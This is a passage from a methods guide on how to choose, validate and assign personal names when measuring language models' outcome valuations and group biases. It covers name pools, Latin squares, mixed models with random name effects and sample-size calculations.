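How to handle names depends on what a researcher wants to measure. Someone comparing the value of a malaria cure with the value of a bridge needs to remove the influence of names or average it out. Someone studying vividness wants to measure the effect of naming, so they need the same outcomes with and without names. Someone studying discrimination wants to measure group effects, so they need names from several groups but no unnamed version. One outcome set can measure all three, but it requires many more texts, so it helps to choose the main target before writing any outcomes.

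### Leaving names out or replacing them

| | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| No name | "A seven-year-old is cured of malaria" | The model may assume a group |
| Role or letter | "Patient K, seven, is cured of malaria" | It sounds clinical, and some roles suggest a gender |
| Invented name | "Tavrin, seven, is cured of malaria" | The model may guess an origin or take the outcome as fiction |
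| Pool of real names | "Aisha, seven, is cured of malaria", with other names in turn | It needs many more texts, and each name has its own effect |

If the aim is only to measure how a model values outcomes, leaving names out is usually best. It takes little effort and adds no variation between names. The model may still assume that an unnamed child belongs to some group, but if it assumes that a child with malaria is African, that is arguably part of what the outcome means.

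Role words and letters distinguish people without naming them. For *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei and colleagues rewrote everyday dilemmas with neutral role words and discarded any dilemma they could not adapt without changing its meaning. They called the people A to D and the answers "option1" and "option2". A researcher who labels the options A and B should use other letters for people, since a model might connect "Patient A" with "Option A".

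Invented names don't belong to anyone famous, but they solve few other problems. A model can still infer a language or region from the spelling, nobody has rated what the names suggest, and an unfamiliar string may split into several tokens. Measuring the effects of the names people have requires a pool of real names.

### Building the pool

Each cell needs several names, a practice that Wells and Windschitl (1999) call stimulus sampling. *Biases in COVID-19 Medical Resource Dilemmas* (Michailidou, 2021), an experiment on humans, is a good template. Michailidou asked 1,842 Americans which of two patients should get the only ventilator, and which of two others should get the only hospital bed. Beforehand, 100 other people guessed race and gender from 31 names. Michailidou used 24 of these names, four for each combination of three races and two genders, and at least 80 per cent of the raters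 had guessed correctly for each one.

The descriptions also stated each patient's income, so participants had less reason to infer it from the name. Participants were 10.4 percentage points more likely to choose women than men and less likely to choose patients with high incomes, but showed no significant preference by race. If the descriptions had omitted income, a preference for poorer patients could have looked like a preference for a racial group.

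Untested names may fail to signal the intended race. Tamkin and colleagues had a language model generate ten first names for each combination of race and gender, then added common surnames. When they checked a sample, raters identified the intended race of every white and Asian name but only 57.8 per cent of the Black names, which included "Naomi Green". They suggest this may partly explain why Claude 2's preference for Black people was weaker with names than with labels.

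Raters recognised non-binary names only 39.4 per cent of the time. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* used names common among both men and women for its non-binary persona, then renamed the persona "unisex", because such a name does not imply that its bearer is non-binary. A study that needs a non-binary cell should probably use a label instead of a name.

For American names, Crabtree and colleagues provide ratings of race, income, education and citizenship, which researchers can browse with the online tool *Validated Names Selection*. Elder and Hayes cover more personal characteristics. For other countries, researchers may have to collect their own ratings. The Belgian study *Signaling ethnic-national origin through names?* recommends doing this before an experiment, and notes that its raters differed from the landlords and employers whom such experiments usually test. Researchers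 can avoid this mismatch by asking the tested model for the ratings.

The next step is to match the cells on perceived class, frequency, age and token count. Matching on class weakens the racial signal. In Crabtree and colleagues' surveys, respondents expected people with Black and Hispanic names to have less education and income than people with white names. A matched pool must therefore favour Black names that suggest a higher class and white names that suggest a lower one, and Gaddis's respondents recognised the race of such names less often. If a pool used only the Black names with the most educated mothers and the white names with the least educated, the measured effect would be about 24 per cent of the true group effect. It seems better to match roughly, add surnames that strengthen the signal, and state the family's income where an outcome has room for it.

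One source for name frequency is *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and last names* (Rosenman, Olivella and Imai, 2023), which gives the racial make-up of 136,000 first names from the voter files of six southern US states. Because voters are adults, birth records are a better guide to which names suit a seven-year-old.

Frequency and age probably deserve more attention than token count. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, all five models in the main analysis tended to choose the more popular name, and four of them tended to choose names from an older generation. The names they chose most often were about as long in tokens as the average name. However, the pool contained only popular American names, so token count might still matter when comparing Emily with a name that splits into four tokens.

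The last step is to remove names with famous bearers, checking each full name as well as the first name alone.

### Assigning names to outcomes

The most complete design gives every outcome to every cell. Here is a small version with two names per cell:

| | No name | White girl | White boy | Arab girl | Arab boy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| … is cured of malaria | A seven-year-old | Emily, Claire | Connor, Jake | Aisha, Layla | Omar, Khalid |
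| … wins a scholarship | A seven-year-old | Emily, Claire | Connor, Jake | Aisha, Layla | Omar, Khalid |

This full crossing can estimate outcome values, the naming effect and group effects, and can show whether a group effect differs between outcomes. However, it requires many comparisons. With 500 outcomes, four cells and five names per cell, there are 10,000 named texts and 500 unnamed ones. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* used 25 comparisons per text, and at that rate the fit would need 262,500 comparisons.

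Crossing is more practical with few outcomes. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) tested a single start-up pitch, crossing two genders, six origins, three names per combination of gender and origin, two levels of education and three university countries. The researchers submitted each of the 216 resulting versions 25 times. GPT-4o generated the names, so they reflect what at least one language model associates with each group. The researchers acknowledge that they did not validate the names and that three per combination is few.

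A Latin square spreads the same crossing over several smaller outcome sets. Each outcome appears once per set, and each cell appears equally often in every set. In this layout each name stands for its cell:

| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| … is cured of malaria | Emily | Connor | Aisha | Omar |
| … wins a scholarship | Connor | Aisha | Omar | Emily |
| … escapes a house fire | Aisha | Omar | Emily | Connor |
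| … learns to swim | Omar | Emily | Connor | Aisha |

In experiments with people, this layout keeps a participant from seeing the same outcome twice. A language model has no memory of earlier queries, so the main benefit is that no set contains two versions of the same outcome. A forced choice between two such versions could reveal the purpose of the test.

Running only one of the sets is not enough if the outcome values matter, because the names can distort them. In Set 2, Connor is cured and Aisha wins the scholarship. If the invented name effects applied to both outcomes, the cure would look 0.79 worse relative to the scholarship than if both had the same name. Averaging over all four sets cancels this error. The sets also need some outcomes in common, such as a new bridge, so that a joint fit can place all four sets on one scale.

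Another option is to draw a fresh name for every query and record it:

| Query | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Omar, seven, is cured of malaria | A town gets a new bridge |
| 2 | A town gets a new bridge | Claire, seven, is cured of malaria |
| 3 | Layla, seven, is cured of malaria | Jake, seven, wins a scholarship |

Drawing names at random allows a very large pool without making the experiment larger. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* drew pairs at random from lists of 500 names for each gender and decade. Half the rounds paired names of the same gender from different decades, and the rest paired names of different genders from the same decade, so only one attribute varied at a time. With so many names, no single one could have much influence.

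Researchers should redraw the name for every query. If they draw one name per outcome and keep it, the name's effect becomes a fixed error in that outcome's utility, and repeating the question doesn't remove it.

### The same name or cell on both sides

When both outcomes have a beneficiary, a researcher can also match the two sides of each pair:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Same name | Aisha, seven, is cured of malaria | Aisha, seven, wins a scholarship |
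| Same cell | Aisha, seven, is cured of malaria | Layla, seven, wins a scholarship |

If a name adds the same amount to every outcome, it cancels when it appears on both sides. With $g$ for the combined effect of gender and ethnicity,

$$(\beta_{\text{cure}} + \nu + g + \delta) - (\beta_{\text{prize}} + \nu + g + \delta) = \beta_{\text{cure}} - \beta_{\text{prize}}$$

This design works well for measuring outcome values, but it can't measure an overall naming effect or group effect because both cancel out. It does not cancel a group effect that depends on the outcome. If a model prefers to help Arab children with malaria but has no such preference over scholarships, the cure will do better in pairs about Aisha than in pairs about Emily. Rotating the cells from pair to pair averages this effect out over the pool and lets the researcher see how large it is.

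Using the same name may also make the options seem to describe one girl. The question then becomes whether Aisha would rather have her health or a scholarship, and Option B may imply that she still has malaria. This is different from asking whether to cure one child or reward another. Using the same name is safest when the researcher wants to ask about one person, or when the prompt states that the options concern different children.

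Using two names from the same cell avoids the ambiguity without extra instructions. The group effect still cancels under the same assumption, leaving only the difference between the two name-specific effects, which averages out over many pairs of names. Neither version of matching works when the other outcome is a bridge, because a bridge has no beneficiary to name.

### What random names do to the fitted utilities

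Drawing a new random name for each query removes the systematic error of using a single name but adds noise. Suppose each query compares curing a named child with the bridge. Let $\mu$ be the utility difference averaged over the pool of names, and let $u$ be the drawn name's deviation from that average, normally distributed with variance $\tau^2$. As in the four-name example, the ordinary noise in the model's choices has variance 1.

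The model picks the cure when $\mu$, $u$ and the ordinary noise add up to more than zero. If the researcher ignores which name each query contained, $u$ is simply more noise, and the total variance is $1 + \tau^2$. The probability of picking the cure is

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\tau^2}}\right)$$

The fitted difference is therefore $\mu$ divided by $\sqrt{1+\tau^2}$, which is always closer to zero than $\mu$. For the four invented names, $\tau^2$ is about 0.0945 and the difference shrinks by about 4 per cent. Their choice frequencies average 66.25 per cent, or 0.419 in probit units, whereas their utilities average 0.439. If both options contain independently drawn names, the name variance doubles and the difference shrinks by about 8 per cent.

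An outcome set usually mixes named children with bridges and unnamed children, and only comparisons that involve a named child shrink. This can change the ranking and the exchange rates, which would stay the same if all comparisons shrank by the same proportion.

This matters most for the naming effect. In the example, the named cure drops from 0.439 to 0.419 while the unnamed one stays at 0.253, so the estimated naming effect falls 11 per cent, from 0.186 to 0.166. The direction of the error depends on the reference. If the bridge were one unit more attractive, both versions of the cure would lose to it more often than not. Shrinkage would then move the named version up towards the bridge, and the estimated naming effect would rise to about 0.21.

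Mazeika and colleagues' version of the Thurstonian model estimates a separate variance for each outcome, so noise from varying the names can raise the variance of the named outcomes while leaving their average utilities roughly right. The language model would then appear less consistent about those outcomes, though the inconsistency comes from the researcher changing the names.

With many answers for each name, the remedy is to convert each name's frequency to probit units before averaging. With only a few answers per name this fails, because a name may win every time, which gives it an infinite value in probit units.

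### Names as random effects

A mixed model handles sparse data better. It estimates some quantities as fixed values and treats others as draws from a distribution whose spread it also estimates. For outcome $o$ with name $n$ from cell $c$, the utility and the choice probability could be

$$V = \beta_o + \nu + g_c + u_n + w_{oc}$$

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi(V_A - V_B + \pi)$$

The outcome's base value $\beta_o$, the naming effect $\nu$ and the cell's departure from the pool average $g_c$ are fixed. An unnamed outcome has only $\beta_o$. The name-specific effect $u_n$ is drawn from a normal distribution with variance $s^2$, and $w_{oc}$ lets the cell's effect vary between outcomes. The constant $\pi$ is the advantage of being listed first. Including $u_n$ in the model avoids the shrinkage in the other estimates that comes from ignoring the names.

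The case for treating names this way comes from research on language. In *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*, Clark (1973) criticised psychologists who tested a few words and drew conclusions about words in general. According to Chang and Lane (2016) in *Generalizing across stimuli as well as subjects*, Clark showed that if an analysis ignores differences between words, the probability of a false positive approaches 1 as the number of participants grows.

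Chang and Lane illustrate the problem with invented ratings of three ice creams and three cakes. In one data set, every ice cream averages at least 6 and every cake less than 4.5. In another, each person gives the same average ratings, but one cake scores 8 and the other two score about 2. An analysis that averages over flavours gives $p = 0.024$ for both data sets. A mixed model gives 0.024 for the first but 0.384 for the second, where a different choice of cakes could easily have reversed the result.

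Language models increase the risk of mistaking a name effect for a group effect because extra answers are so easy to collect. Suppose there is no group effect, each group has one name, and name-specific effects have a standard deviation of 0.3. Near a choice frequency of 60 per cent, an analysis that ignores names would find a significant group difference in about 45 per cent of studies with 100 answers per group, 80 per cent with 1,000 and 93 per cent with 10,000. With ten names per group and 10,000 answers per group, the same analysis would still find one in about 80 per cent of studies.

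Balancing the names across outcomes does not remove this problem. Chang and Lane quote Raaijmakers, who had to tell readers of his own earlier article that the belief that counterbalanced designs need no analysis of individual items "is absolutely untrue". A Latin square pairs each name with each outcome, but it does not establish that other names would give the same result.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, recommend mixed models in which both participants and stimuli are random. A study of one language model has no sample of participants, which can make random effects seem unnecessary. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, reason this way about participants. They fitted a plain logit model to language models' choices between hotel rooms because repeated answers from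 one model in one configuration vary only through sampling noise, not through stable differences between decision-makers.

That argument holds for hotel rooms, which the researchers described by a fixed list of features, but not for names, which differ from one another in stable ways. For a claim about a single model, it is often enough to average the answers for each name and compare the groups using those averages. For a claim about language models in general, the models are also a sample and need their own random effects.

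Published studies of language models often include only some of these terms. Tamkin and colleagues let the effect of each demographic group vary across their 70 kinds of decision but included no term for individual names. Their error margins for the version with names therefore cover uncertainty about the decisions but not about the choice of names.

Random effects also assume that the names are a random sample from some population. A pool matched on class, with celebrity names removed, is not a random sample of all names, so the results apply at most to names that would pass the same filters.

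### How many names and how many answers

For a difference between two groups with $K$ names each, the choice of names contributes a standard error of $\sqrt{2s^2/K}$, the same quantity as in the earlier calculation for hiring experiments. Sampling the model's answers adds to it. With $N$ answers per group, divided evenly among the names, and choice frequencies near 60 per cent, the total is about

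$$\sqrt{\frac{2s^2}{K} + \frac{3.2}{N}}$$

The table uses $s = 0.3$.

| Names per group | 100 answers | 1,000 answers | 10,000 answers | Unlimited answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

More answers per name cannot reduce the error below the value in the last column. A researcher with ten names and 1,000 answers per group would gain little from collecting 9,000 more, but could nearly halve the error by dividing the original 1,000 among 50 names. The gap of 0.216 between girls and boys in the malaria example would be undetectable with one name per group and fairly clear with 50.

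Estimating the naming effect takes fewer names per cell than comparing two cells, because the estimate averages over the whole pool. With four cells of ten names each, the choice of names adds an error of 0.05 to the naming effect, compared with 0.13 to a difference between two cells. The unnamed version then limits the precision of the estimate, so it needs a large share of the answers.

The value of $s$ is a guess until someone measures it for the model and outcomes in question. A pilot could take 20 names from one cell and collect a few hundred answers for each. The spread of the name averages, with sampling error subtracted, would estimate $s$ to within roughly a fifth.

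Some pools contain fewer independent names than they appear to. For each of their four main groups, Crabtree and colleagues combined ten first names with ten surnames, producing 100 full names that share so many parts that they behave more like ten names than a hundred. Reusing one small pool in all 500 outcomes is also a problem, because a name that a model favours will usually raise the measured value of every outcome in which it appears. Giving different outcomes different names from a large pool is better.

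Very small pools also limit significance tests. One test shuffles the group labels among the names and counts how often the shuffled labels produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. Six names divide into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.1. With five names per group, there are 252 ways, and the smallest p-value is about 0.008.

### Checks before trusting a result

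Every pair should appear in both orders. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, the odds of choosing the first name were between 2.5 and 22 times the odds of choosing the second. At the upper end, a model picks the second option about 4 per cent of the time. If a name doubles the odds of the second option, that rises to about 8 per cent, a difference of about one answer in 20, which a small sample will miss.

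Some comparisons should have an obvious answer, such as curing ten children instead of one, and a wrong answer is a warning sign. Reusens and colleagues excluded several small models that kept choosing the first room regardless of its features and whose fitted utilities implied that they preferred to pay more. A naming effect estimated from choices like these would be meaningless.

A run with a neutral option is useful because forced answers can make a slight leaning look like a strong preference, as the tests with nationalities showed. The researcher should report neutral answers and refusals for each cell. If a model declines more often when the beneficiary has an Arab name, discarding the refusals could create or hide a group effect.

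Models should also answer with and without reasoning. A request to reason makes the prompt longer, which could change the answers by itself. Morla and colleagues therefore added a control instruction of the same length that did not ask for reasoning. If a difference appears with both instructions, it does not come from the reasoning.

They also planted a known bias in their data to confirm that their analysis could find it. A researcher can do the same for an outcome set by simulating choices with a chosen naming effect and group effect, then running the full analysis on them. This costs little and will often show that a design has too few names before the researcher pays for any queries.

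Finally, the study should be repeated with a second list of names. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that a replication needs new stimuli as much as new participants, and often more stimuli. Name lists agreed almost perfectly in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, which is encouraging, but each of its three lists had 50 names per cell, so lists of five could agree much less. All three lists also used the names most strongly associated with each group, so they may share the same class differences. A second list chosen by another rule, such as matching on perceived income, would be a harder test.

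### When the pool matches no real population

A pool with equal numbers of white and Arab names, half of them girls', resembles no country's children. A critic could fairly object that its average naming effect describes nobody. But a researcher can estimate the effect for each cell first and choose the weights afterwards:

$$\nu_w = \sum_c w_c\, \nu_c$$

Here $\nu_c$ is the average difference between the named and unnamed versions in cell $c$, and $w_c$ is that cell's share of the target population. If 90 per cent of the children in that population are white and 10 per cent are Arab, with equal numbers of girls and boys, the naming effect in the invented example changes from 0.186 to −0.044. Neither figure is more correct, since they apply to different populations. A report should therefore give the cell estimates so that readers can apply their own weights.

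Reweighting reduces precision somewhat. With ten names per cell and $s = 0.3$, the error from the choice of names rises from 0.047 to 0.061. Sampling names in proportion to the population would avoid this loss but would leave only four Arab names in a pool of 40. The error for the difference between white and Arab names would be 0.16, compared with 0.09 for the balanced pool. A balanced pool is therefore the better starting point unless the researcher cares only about one population's average.

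The same method can give common names more weight than rare ones within a cell. If the weights differ too much, a few very common names get most of the weight, which removes the benefit of a large pool.

Weighting cannot add groups that the pool lacks, so no weighting of Emily, Connor, Aisha and Omar will represent children in sub-Saharan Africa. Population data may also lack the right categories. Rosenman and colleagues sort people into five broad racial and ethnic groups, none of them specifically for Arabs, so their figures could not provide the weights for this example.
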